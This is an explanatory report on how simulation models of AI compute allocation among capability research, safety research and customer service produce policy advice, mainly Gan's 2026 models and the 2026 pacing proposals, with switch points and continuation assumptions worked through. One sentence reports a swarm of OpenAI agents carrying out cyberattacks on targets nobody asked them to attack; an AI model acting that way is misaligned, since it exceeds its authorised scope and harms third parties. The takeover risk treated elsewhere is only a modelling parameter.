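# Sensitivity of Policy Recommendations from Simulation Models of AI Compute and Safety Spending

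## How a budget-constrained model produces policy advice

Building and running advanced AI takes compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them working. A company has three main uses for its compute. It can serve customers by running finished models to answer questions or write code, which is called inference. It can do capability research, which makes AI models more powerful. Or it can do safety research, which aims to make those models less likely to cause harm. These uses compete because a chip that is training a stronger model can't serve customers or test safeguards at the same time. Governments and charities face the same kind of choice with money, and a country deciding how fast to let AI develop faces it with time.

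Economists and AI researchers have written mathematical models of AI compute and safety spending. A typical model fixes a budget and computes which use of it most reduces the probability of a catastrophe, often an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The result is policy advice, such as to divert compute from customers to safety, spend a certain share of national income on safety, or slow development early. This follows strictly from the model's assumptions, but many of them are guesses, and a modest change in one can reverse the advice.

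### The parts of a model

Budget-constrained models typically share six parts. The first two are a decision-maker, such as a regulator, a government or a charitable foundation, and the set of actions it can take. The third is an objective, a quantity to minimize or maximize, which here is usually the probability of catastrophe. The fourth is a budget constraint, which limits what a policy may use up, whether money, compute, customer services or delay. The fifth is a set of equations linking each action to the risk, for instance by making safety compute build up knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model. The sixth is a rule for choosing, such as funding whichever action removes the most risk per unit of budget until the budget runs out. The model's recommendation is the action that ranks best under the objective and the constraints.

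In a recent example, the economist Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator who moves a company's compute among its three uses to minimise the chance of catastrophe. The regulator must stay within a limit on delay and a service budget, which caps the discounted value of AI services that customers give up.

Many of these models express danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. The same proportional cut in hazard can lower the probability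 by very different amounts depending on the starting risk, which matters when comparing policies. Halving the cumulative hazard reduces a 75 percent risk to 50 percent, but a 25 percent risk only to about 13 percent.

### Two sources of safety: an invented example

Suppose a decision-maker can buy extra safety from two sources. Source A removes 4 units of risk for a cost of 2, and source B removes 5 units for a cost of 3. (The numbers are invented, and the decision-maker can buy any amount of either source at the same rate.) Per unit of cost, A removes 2 units of risk and B removes about 1.67. With a budget of 6, spending everything on A removes 12 units and spending everything on B removes 10, so the recommendation is A. This is a marginal comparison, meaning that it depends on how much risk the next unit of spending would remove at each source, even though B's package removes more risk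 in total.

If B's cost falls to 2.5, B removes 2 units per unit of cost and ties with A. Below 2.5, B comes first. The value of an assumption at which the recommended action changes, such as 2.5 here, is called a switch point. The other three numbers have switch points too. With the other numbers at their original values, B also overtakes A if B removes more than 6 units, if A's cost rises above 2.4, or if A removes fewer than about 3.3 units. A shift of 17 to 20 percent in any one number is enough to change the recommendation, so a modeller who knows B's cost only to within a factor of two cannot be sure which source to recommend.

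A reversal is a change in assumptions that makes a model rank a different action first. The simplest kind changes a parameter, one of the numbers in the model. If B's cost is 2.4 instead of 3, B removes about 2.08 units per unit of cost and ranks first.

Changing a model's structure, meaning the form of its equations, can also reverse its recommendation. So far, the example has assumed that the risk removed is proportional to spending. Suppose source A instead has diminishing returns, so that spending c on it removes 4√(c/2) units. Spending 2 on A still removes 4 units, so the new equation matches the only figure the example gives for A. But the first small sums spent on A now remove a lot of risk, and later sums remove less. Once spending on A reaches 0.72, any further money removes more risk if it goes to B. With a budget of 2, the best plan therefore puts 0.72 into A and 1.28 into B, which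 removes about 4.5 units, compared with 4 for A alone. The recommendation changes from spending everything on A to spending most of the budget on B, although the original figures for both sources still hold.

Scope covers the actors, costs and period that a model includes. In the example with proportional returns, buying A's package might also cause a loss of 0.5 some years later, after the period that the model covers in detail. A model's assumptions about that later time are its continuation. Counting the later loss raises A's cost from 2 to 2.5, so A's rate falls to 1.6 units per unit of cost and B comes first. A modeller who varied A's cost would have found the switch point at 2.4, but nothing in the original model gives a reason to try costs that high, because the loss occurs in a period that the model leaves out.

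### Predicted risk, ranking and amount

A budget-constrained model can produce a predicted level of risk, a ranking of policies and a recommended amount to spend. These outputs depend on different assumptions, and readers easily confuse them.

If the total risk in the example starts at 10 units, spending 2 on A leaves 6. If it starts at 20, the same spending leaves 16. The predicted risk has more than doubled, but A is still better than B by the same margin. An error in such a model's headline risk therefore doesn't by itself make its advice wrong.

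The recommendation can also change when the outcome barely does. If B's cost drops from 2.6 to 2.4, the ranking flips, but the risk that remains under the best use of a budget of 2 falls only from 6 units to about 5.8. Near a switch point, a small change in an input can therefore reverse the recommendation, but a wrong choice adds little risk unless the true value lies well past that point.

The example divided a given budget. To recommend the size of the budget, a modeller must also assume a value for removing risk. Suppose spending goes only to source A, with diminishing returns, and each unit of risk removed is worth v units of cost. Spending should then stop at 2v², where one more unit of cost removes risk worth exactly one unit. Doubling v quadruples the recommended spending. The comparison of A with B didn't use v, so two people who disagree strongly about how much to spend on safety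 may still agree about where to spend it first.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing, which means controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. About a week later, in August, a forecasting group published a set of tentative rules for American companies, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group would begin, if necessary, with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, and then move to one or more of these rules:

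- Compute floors. Each company would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on external inference, meaning service to outside customers, and at least 25 percent on transparent safety research. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research.
- An age limit. Companies could use AI models to do AI research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A monthly risk cap. Each company would have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors with employee-level access.

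The floors and the age limit are alternatives in the group's plan. The group considers a well-run risk cap the best regime, but thinks it needs more preparation and is more open to pressure from companies and abuse by governments.

"Transparent" in the safety floor means that companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors then don't have to decide whether an experiment is safety or capability research, a distinction the group thinks regulators would struggle to make. A company that did capability research on its published share would pay for all of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. Some safety research still makes models more capable, so when the AI Futures Project simulated the floors, it assumed a side effect as large as an extra 5 percent of compute for capability research, which doubles the share that the floors leave for it. That figure is a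 parameter in the same sense as in the invented example.

The proposals also assume a delay budget. The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. Domestic rules can therefore provide about a year of delay, and whether that delay does more good early or late depends on which capability levels carry most of the danger.

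In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. His plan starts with outside evaluators embedded in each company, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally worldwide. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he outlined principles for legislation, including limits on how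 fast AI may improve itself.

The American government has obtained a different kind of commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the signatory companies had already adopted several of these practices. The accord sets no share of compute for safety, so a company could comply fully whether it spent 1 percent or 30 percent of its compute on safety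 research.

As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These figures are hard to compare with the 25 percent floor, because OpenAI's is a share of a fixed stock of compute, Bengio and colleagues' is a share of research spending, and the floor is a share of everything a company runs.

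They also don't specify which uses of compute should shrink. Gan assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Applied to that split, the AI Futures Project's floors would raise both the safety and customer shares, with the entire increase coming from capability research. A regulator could instead raise safety to 25 percent by taking 20 points from customers and leaving capability research unchanged. The safety share would be the same under both options, but the effects on the pace of development and on customers would be very different. A budget-constrained model can be used to choose between such options.

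### Example figures that became inputs

To show how a monthly risk cap might work, the AI Futures Project gave figures "for the sake of example". It supposed that a full-speed takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would last 18 months. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75 percent, and supposed that regulation could lower this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

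The group's 1 percent cap is based on the same figures. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of about 0.51, or just under 1 percent per company per month if spread evenly over three companies and 18 months. But regulation that slows development also lengthens the takeoff period. If it added a year, the same total risk would allow each company an average of only about 0.6 percent a month. (The group would let the cap exceed the average in riskier months.) The size of the cap therefore depends on how long the takeoff lasts under the cap, which the example does not specify.

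Later models have taken these example figures as inputs. Both of Gan's papers use the 18 months and the 75 percent, and turn the year that China would need to catch up into a 12-month limit on delay. They calibrate their models to these figures, choosing parameter values so that the models reproduce them. Calibration targets can be measurements, but here they are the AI Futures Project's judgments, so Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario and not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe. When such a model shows a 75 percent risk at full speed, it is reproducing a figure used to calibrate it. As Gan points out, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so its value in the scenario also comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

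## A model of who should give up compute for safety research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, released the compute allocation model in October 2026 and revised it in November. In the model, a regulator wants a single AI company to do more safety research and must decide whether the compute for it should come from serving customers during the takeoff period or from capability research. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the regulator should take the compute from customers.

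### Compute and the pace of research

Gan divides the company's compute into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customer service (i, for inference). The shares start at 50, 5 and 45 percent and always add up to 100. The company's total compute, K, starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so K = 2^(t/6) after t months. The regulator can change the split but not the total.

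Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. With Gan's baseline numbers, it grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ₀ · 10^F · √(xK)

Here xK is the amount of compute used for capability research. The square root gives it diminishing returns, so doubling research compute speeds up progress by about 41 percent. The factor 10^F represents the help AI models give with the research, which makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff period as at the start. The constant φ₀ sets the overall speed, and Gan chooses it so that a company that keeps its starting split finishes in 18 months. Gan calls this reference path "full speed".

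Progress on this path accelerates because compute grows while the models doing the research improve. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Growing compute also shortens the delay from a research cut, because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels. A company that halved its research share would finish in month 22.1, which is 4.1 months late. If compute stayed constant, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months.

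### Safety knowledge and hazard

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

The bracket equals 1 at the starting safety share of 5 percent, so σ is the knowledge that a month of safety work adds at that share. Gan's value for σ is about 0.086. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

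Growth in the company's total compute speeds up capability research but not safety research, because only the safety share appears in the knowledge equation. Gan relaxes this assumption in a separate exercise on uncertain safety technology.

Knowledge lowers the monthly hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The function h(F) is state risk, which accrues with time spent at a capability level. The function k(F) is step risk, which accrues with each gain in capability. A company that stays longer at a dangerous level takes on more state risk, but the step risk of passing through that level is the same at any speed. The last factor, e^(−S), is the fraction of the danger that safety knowledge does not remove. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard from then on and takes about eight months at the starting split.

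Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H. The baseline includes no hazard after takeoff ends, on the assumption that the danger is over by then, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under human control can help align its successors.

Nobody has the data to estimate h and k, so Gan constructs them. At full speed, half of the cumulative hazard is state risk and half is step risk, and three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range. Since the company crosses that half in about three months, most of the danger comes in the last sixth of the takeoff period. Gan scales both functions so that the total hazard at full speed is 1.386, which reproduces the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk.

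The value of σ comes from the same group's judgment that regulation could lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan imagines that the company stops all capability progress for 12 months at the start, with its compute frozen and 5 percent of it still in safety research, and picks the σ that brings the risk down to 40 percent. During the pause, state risk at the starting level adds about 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. The knowledge gained in that extra year reduces the hazard of the takeoff from 1.386 to about 0.493. The sum is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

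The AI Futures Project's 40 percent referred to a monthly risk cap in force throughout the takeoff period, not to an early pause. Gan chose to read the figure as the result of such a pause, which makes safety research very productive in the model. One year of work with 5 percent of a company's compute removes almost two thirds of all the hazard that follows.

### Customer services and the regulator's limits

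To compare sacrifices, Gan needs a value for the services that customers receive. Per month, it is

b = e^(−rt) · √(10^F · i · K)

Customers benefit from the compute that serves them, iK, and from the quality of the models running on it, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period (the factor 10^F). The square root again gives diminishing returns, so the last unit of customer compute is worth half as much as the average unit. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The result is an index of services, not an amount of money. Gan's general equation also caps i at the largest share customers can use, but in the baseline they can use any share.

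The model must also cover the time after the takeoff period. Capability research has nothing left to achieve at F = 1, so in the baseline all of its compute goes to customers, who then receive 95 percent of the company's compute. Safety research keeps the other 5 percent.

The regulator chooses the three shares over time to make H as small as possible, and must satisfy three conditions:

- The discounted services that customers lose, compared with full speed, must stay within the service budget.
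- No capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than at full speed. This deadline stands in for a foreign rival catching up.
- The company must eventually complete the takeoff.

Gan's baseline service budget is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. That comes to 3.61 of about 31.3 index units, or roughly two months of average service. The regulator also cannot raise research above 50 percent or lower safety below 5 percent.

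Customers lose some service, now or later, whichever source the regulator uses. If the regulator takes compute from capability research, customers keep their current share, but better models and the large expansion of service at the end of takeoff both arrive later. The service budget includes those losses too. The model contains no prices, so it can't determine who would bear the financial cost.

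### Moving one percentage point

Suppose first that the regulator takes all the extra safety compute from customers and keeps the shares constant. The budget then allows the customer share to fall from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. At that split, Gan compares the two possible sources of one more percentage point of safety compute.

Moving a percentage point of compute from customers to safety research causes no delay, because neither the research share nor the amount of compute in capability research changes. Customers lose 0.39 index units of service. Safety knowledge grows a little faster, and the cumulative hazard falls by about 0.033.

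A point from capability research adds the same amount to the safety share, but it also slows the company down. Completion moves back by 0.11 months, or about three and a half days. To see what the delay does to the hazard, it helps to add up the danger over capability levels instead of months:

H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)/u(F) + k(F)] · e^(−a·T(F)) dF

In this formula, u(F) is the pace of progress at level F, T(F) is the month in which the company reaches that level, and a is the knowledge that safety research adds each month. Slower research makes T(F) larger, so the company reaches every later level with more knowledge. It also makes u(F) smaller, so the company spends more time at each level and faces state risk for longer.

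At Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge matters much more. Per percentage point, the additional time to learn removes about 0.010 of cumulative hazard, and the longer exposure puts back about 0.002. The pace drops most at the start of the takeoff period, where state risk is low. The delay accumulates and is longest near the end, where most of the danger lies. Together with the direct effect of more safety compute, a point from research removes about 0.041 of hazard, which is 25 percent more than a point from customers. (This advantage depends on productive safety research. If σ were below about a sixth of its baseline value, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra time to learn.)

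But customers also lose more when the point comes from research, 0.66 index units compared with 0.39. About 0.30 of the 0.66 comes from model improvements reaching customers later. The other 0.36 comes from takeoff ending later, since customers wait longer for their share to jump to 95 percent.

| One more percentage point for safety research | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
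|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of takeoff | none | 0.11 months |
| Reduction in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Cost in services (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Hazard removed per index unit of cost | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Like source B in the invented example, capability research removes more risk per package but less per unit of cost. Services are the scarce resource in this model, so the regulator should choose by the last row and take the point from customers.

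### The funding threshold

The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that customers receive 95 percent after takeoff. It describes a world that doesn't exist yet, and it accounts for more than half of the loss from taking compute from research. Gan therefore works out how large the customer share after takeoff has to be for taking compute from customers to remain the smaller loss.

A point of compute taken from research removes 1.25 times as much hazard as a point taken from customers, so research is the better source if customers lose less than 1.25 times as much, or about 0.49 index units. Late improvements in the models already account for 0.30 units of loss. That leaves 0.19 units for the 0.11-month delay in the end of takeoff, or at most about 1.74 units per month of delay. Just before takeoff ends, customers receive services worth about 5.1 units a month. Research is therefore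 the better source if the end of takeoff raises that flow by less than 34 percent, and customers are if the increase is larger.

The last step converts the flow of services into a share of compute. Services grow with the square root of the customer share, so a 34 percent rise in services requires the share to grow by a factor of 1.343², or about 1.8, from 35.2 percent to 63.5 percent. This is the funding threshold. If customers' share of compute after takeoff is above it, taking extra safety compute from them loses less value than taking it from the other source.

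As a formula, the threshold is

i* = i · (1 + π)², where π = (c·ρ − q)/(ℓ·b)

The symbols stand for the following quantities, with costs and delays given per percentage point:

- i is the customer share before takeoff ends, 35.2 percent.
- c is the service cost of taking a point from customers, 0.39.
- ρ is the hazard removed by a point from research divided by the hazard removed by a point from customers, 1.25.
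- q is the cost of late improvements in the models, 0.30.
- ℓ is the delay to the end of takeoff, 0.11 months.
- b is the monthly flow of services just before takeoff ends, 5.1.

These values make π about 0.34.

In the baseline, the customer share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent after takeoff, which raises the flow of services by 64 percent, far more than the required 34 percent. The share after takeoff could be wrong by 30 percentage points without changing the recommendation. If customers could never use more than 45 percent, the share would be below the threshold and capability research should give up compute too.

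Customers should give up service during takeoff because they stand to gain so much when it ends, and slowing research would postpone that gain. The larger the gain, the stronger the case for taking compute from customers.

Gan also applies only the 3 percent discount to later services. The model doesn't weight them by the probability that no catastrophe has happened first, although that probability is below one half at the end of the baseline takeoff. This weighting would reduce the value of late services, so delaying the end of takeoff would probably lose less value, which would favor taking compute from research.

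The threshold applies to a small move from one split. A larger service budget pushes the customer share lower, so each further cut does more harm and the threshold rises. To check the advice for larger moves, Gan also searched numerically for the best constant shares when the regulator can cut compute for both customers and research. At the baseline budget, the best shares kept research at 50 percent and took all the extra safety compute from customers, as the marginal comparison predicts.

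### What the advice buys

With constant shares, taking compute from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by about 36 percent. By the end of takeoff, the additional knowledge reduces the hazard by about 43 percent compared with full speed. Less of this knowledge has built up at earlier levels, so the total hazard over takeoff falls by only 38 percent, from 1.386 to 0.860.

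Customers' share of compute falls by more than a fifth, but the company's compute doubles every six months, so the amount customers have is only about two months behind what it would have been at full speed. Every model still arrives on its original date.

The regulator can do better with the same budget by changing the shares during takeoff. Gan divides the capability range into twelve stages and lets the safety share differ between them. The best such rule puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at the start, returns that share to 5 percent halfway through the range, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51.0 percent. Allowing this rule to cut capability research as well lowers that probability by only another 0.002 percentage points.

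A risk of 51 percent is still very high. The regulator in this model minimises risk within a budget but has no upper limit on risk, so the advice can leave risk at an unacceptable level. A somewhat shorter or longer deadline than 12 months would not change the baseline advice, because rules that leave capability research alone use none of the permitted delay.

### Judgments, assumptions and observations

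Four of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 40 percent risk under regulation, and the one year a rival would need to catch up. Gan assumes most of the others, including the starting split, the tenfold gains in research speed and service quality, the square roots, the even division between state and step risk, and the concentration of hazard in the second half of the capability range. Fitting the model to the judgments determines the constants φ₀ and σ and the scale of the hazard functions. The size of the service budget and the discount rate are policy settings that a regulator could change.

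Gan relies much less on observed data, and uses it mostly to check assumed numbers. The six-month doubling time matches Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure, which quadrupled from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Gan treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing AI companies and spending isn't the same as physical compute.

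In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how they allocate compute, and included the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan's 5 percent is not directly comparable because it is a share of all compute. In Gan's starting split, safety has 5 of the 55 points that go to research of either kind, or about 9 percent, which is about one and a half times Anthropic's share. Anthropic's figure covers only one company in one week, and the company labeled the work on a best-effort basis.

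Anthropic's accounts also show a smaller share of compute spending going to paying customers than the assumed 45 percent: at most 38 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude free users, so they don't establish the total customer share. However, a different starting split can change who should give up compute.

The hazard functions have no comparable check, and a match with the 40 percent isn't evidence that safety research works as assumed in the knowledge equation. This problem affects the ranking of the two sources less than it affects the risk figures. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and the pause cut hazard in the same proportion, the threshold would still be 63.5 percent.

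The baseline also assumes that extra safety research does nothing to advance capability, whereas the AI Futures Project assumed a considerable side effect on capability when it simulated its compute floors. With such a side effect, moving a point of compute from customers to safety research would make every later capability level arrive sooner, instead of leaving the pace of development unchanged.

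The model also assumes a single regulated company, which has no aims of its own and can't evade the rule. The regulator can see how the company uses each part of its compute and can enforce any split. The rival is modeled only as a deadline and doesn't react to the company. Total compute follows a fixed path, even though a company that serves its customers less would earn less and might buy fewer chips. Gan keeps the path fixed because companies buy compute well before they use it, and acknowledges that modeling the response would require adding customer revenue, investment and construction times.

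Gan is the sole author of this working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of the output. The staged rules are the best that a numerical search found, but Gan doesn't claim they are the best possible.

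## Reversals caused by what happens after the modelled period

Gan's advice to take safety compute from customers depends on how much compute they get after takeoff. In the baseline, which Gan calls full redeployment, customers get all the compute that capability research no longer needs. With no redeployment, the freed compute can't serve customers, and they never use more than 45 percent.

Both cases are plausible. Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so customers would probably use freed chips at once. But the filing also warns that the company could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and Gan suggests that compute built for training might be an example once training ends.

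### Full redeployment and no redeployment

Under no redeployment, customers only get back the roughly ten points of compute they gave up during takeoff. Their services rise by 13 percent when takeoff ends, well below the switch point of 34 percent. Waiting a little longer for such a small gain loses few services, so taking a percentage point of compute from capability research now loses only 0.37 index units of services instead of 0.66. Research therefore removes 0.111 of cumulative hazard per index unit of lost services, while compute taken from customers still removes 0.084, so research becomes the better source.

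With constant shares and no redeployment, the best rule keeps customers at 45 percent of compute, cuts research from 50 to 40.7 percent and gives safety 14.3 percent. This delays the end of takeoff by 1.17 months. The probability of catastrophe is 54.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent when all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. Between no redeployment and full redeployment, the best constant rule cuts research only if the maximum share of compute that customers can use is below the funding threshold of 63.5 percent. For example, it cuts research to 48.3 percent when that maximum is 60 percent, but leaves research unchanged when it is 65 percent.

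The reversal changes who gives up compute much more than it changes the risk. With twelve stages instead of constant shares, and with no redeployment, also cutting research lowers the risk by only 0.9 percentage points.

A wrong guess about the continuation has different consequences for the two policies. Suppose the regulator cuts research to 40.7 percent, but customers could have used the freed compute. Under Gan's equations, the policy would then use about 6.7 index units, nearly twice the service budget of 3.61. A regulator who takes the compute from customers can't exceed the budget in this way, because that policy causes no delay. Among constant rules, this regulator would at most miss the chance to remove 2.9 points of risk by cutting research.

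### The reference reset

Gan also documents a continuation, the reference reset, that makes the model produce a large, false improvement. During takeoff, customers can use any share of compute that a company offers them. When a company finishes, it returns to the starting split, in which customers get 45 percent of compute and half goes to capability research, which now has nothing left to achieve. A modeller could easily make this assumption, because the starting split is a natural default for a period that the model doesn't study.

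The results look reasonable when the shares are constant. The best rule cuts research to 37.0 percent, and the risk is 54.5 percent, close to the risk without redeployment. The problem appears when the regulator can change the split once, at a chosen capability level.

| | Full redeployment | No redeployment | Reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share customers can use during takeoff | any | 45% | any |
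| Customer share after takeoff | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Best constant rule: research share | 50.0% | 40.7% | 37.0% |
| Best constant rule: probability of catastrophe | 57.7% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Best two-stage rule: research share before and after the switch | 50.0%, 50.0% | 44.6%, 47.2% | 32.3%, 2.0% |
| Best two-stage rule: longest delay | none | 0.5 months | 9.6 months |
| Best two-stage rule: probability of catastrophe | 52.1% | 51.1% | 38.6% |

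Under the reference reset, the best two-stage rule starts with 34.0 percent of compute in safety research, 32.3 percent in capability research and 33.7 percent serving customers. The company reaches the middle of the capability range in about month 17, a little over two months late. The rule then cuts capability research to 2 percent, the lowest share Gan allows, and safety research to 5 percent, which leaves 93 percent for customers. With so little capability research, the second half of the range takes about ten months instead of three, and takeoff ends in month 27.6.

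The apparent risk is 38.6 percent, 19 percentage points lower than when customers fund safety at a constant share. Some of that difference comes from being able to change the split, but the apparent risk is still 13.5 points lower than with the best two-stage rule under full redeployment.

The improvement depends on services recovered after month 18. By month 18, customers under the two-stage rule have lost 21.76 percent of the services a full-speed takeoff would have provided, almost twice the limit of 11.5 percent. They regain 10.25 percentage points between month 18 and month 27.6, which brings the net loss back to the limit.

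The recovery is possible because the company that the rule slows down is competing with a finished company that serves customers badly. The finished company has the best models, with a quality of 10, but gives customers only 45 percent of its compute. The slowed company has weaker models, with a quality of 10^F, and gives customers 93 percent. It provides more services once its model quality times its customer share is larger:

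10^F × 0.93 > 10 × 0.45

This happens at a capability of about 0.68, which the company reaches around month 23. Just before the company finishes, its customers receive 1.44 times the services that the finished company's customers receive. When it finishes, its customers' share falls to 45 percent and they lose that advantage.

Near the end of takeoff, each further month of delay therefore adds services instead of reducing them. The regulator can put this gain toward safety research in the first half, when it protects against almost all the danger still to come. Delay seems to make up for the services it loses, so a looser limit on research cuts leads to more delay. When Gan lowered the research floor from 2 to 0.5 percent, the best rule used all 12 months that the deadline permits, and the apparent risk fell to 35.9 percent.

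The gain disappears under either of the other continuations. With full redeployment, the finished company has better models and gives customers 95 percent, so the slowed company can never overtake it. Under Gan's equations, the same two-stage rule would lose more than 36 index units, about ten times the budget. With no redeployment, customers can't use more than 45 percent at any time, so raising their share to 93 percent adds nothing. The rule would still lose more than seven times the budget.

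The benefit that the reference reset attributes to delay actually comes from letting customers use idle compute. A finished company could provide the same benefit without added risk, because the hazard after takeoff doesn't depend on how the company divides its remaining compute between customers and pointless research. Gan proves more generally that, with the full-speed path held fixed, giving customers all the compute they can use after takeoff never raises the hazard or uses up more of the service budget.

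### When freed compute reaches customers slowly

The baseline in Gan's model unrealistically assumes that full redeployment happens overnight. A slower handover that begins when takeoff ends strengthens the model's case for finishing on time, even though customers would gain less at first.

Suppose customers' share of compute restarts at 45 percent after takeoff and rises to 95 percent over the next 6, 12 or 24 months. Finishing one month earlier brings every step of that rise forward by a month. Because total compute is growing quickly, the discounted value of a given customer share rises by about 5.5 percent a month, so later steps are worth more than the same steps taken immediately. The gain from finishing rises from 64 percent of the existing flow of services to 73, 84 and 116 percent, respectively. All three are further above 34 percent than the baseline is, and customers remain the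 cheaper source.

The calendar can also limit how much compute customers are able to use, for example if businesses need several years to reorganise their work around AI, whatever one company does. Finishing early then gives customers only what they can use on that date. Gan lets the usable share rise steadily from 45 percent at the start of takeoff to 100 percent in some later month, A. At month 18 it is

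45 + 55 × 18/A percent

The usable share at the end of takeoff equals the threshold of 63.5 percent when A is 53.5 months. If customers can use everything by month 48, the share is 65.6 percent and customers should give up the compute. If they need until month 60, it is 61.5 percent and research should give up some too. The exact switch point matters very little here, because with month 60 the best constant rule cuts research only from 50 to 49.1 percent, which lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. With month 72, the improvement is still only 0.12 points.

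### Danger that continues after takeoff

The baseline assumption that danger ends with takeoff looks at least as fragile as the assumption about customers. Gan tests the takeoff assumption by letting the state risk of the final capability level continue at either full or quarter strength. Step risk stops because capability no longer grows. Safety research continues at 5 percent of compute, so the remaining danger gradually shrinks.

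When the continuing danger is at full strength and customers fund safety at the baseline budget, 82 percent of the total hazard comes after takeoff. Including this later hazard raises the funding threshold only from 63.5 to 65.8 percent, and no amount of continuing danger can raise it above 66.2 percent. The later danger depends on how much the company has learned by the end of takeoff, and a point of compute from research adds 1.29 times as much knowledge by then as a point from customers. The threshold changes little because this ratio is close to the 1.25 ratio for hazard removed during takeoff.

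The predicted risk changes enormously. Gan calculates it for a constant rule with 50 percent of compute in research and 14.5 percent in safety:

| State risk that continues after takeoff | Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| A quarter | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| All of it | 99.98% | 99.25% |

In the last row, the extra safety research removes more than 40 percent of the cumulative hazard, but the probability falls by less than one percentage point because so much hazard remains. The probabilities are high partly because Gan adds the later danger to the baseline hazard without recalibrating the model to a 75 percent risk.

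A stable threshold is of little use to a regulator who believes the last row. The obvious alternative is to stop before the final capability level, but Gan requires the company to complete takeoff within the deadline, so the model can be used to rank ways of reaching that level but not to recommend stopping short of it.

### The period behind a percentage budget

The continuation also affects the size of the service budget. The baseline budget permits a loss of 3.61 index units, which is 11.5 percent of the services of a full-speed takeoff. Over five years, a company that kept its starting split would provide about 985 units, because its compute would double ten times and most of the services would come late. A regulator who applied 11.5 percent to that total would permit a loss of about 113 units, or 31 times the baseline budget. If customers received 95 percent of compute after takeoff,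 the larger five-year total would raise that ratio to about 45.

A limit of 113 units would barely restrict what the regulator does to customers during takeoff, since serving them nothing for those 18 months would be a loss of only 31.3 units. The limit would also reverse the advice. Gan finds that, even under full redeployment, taking the next point of safety compute from research causes the smaller loss once the budget exceeds about 30 percent of takeoff services, and 113 units is about 360 percent.

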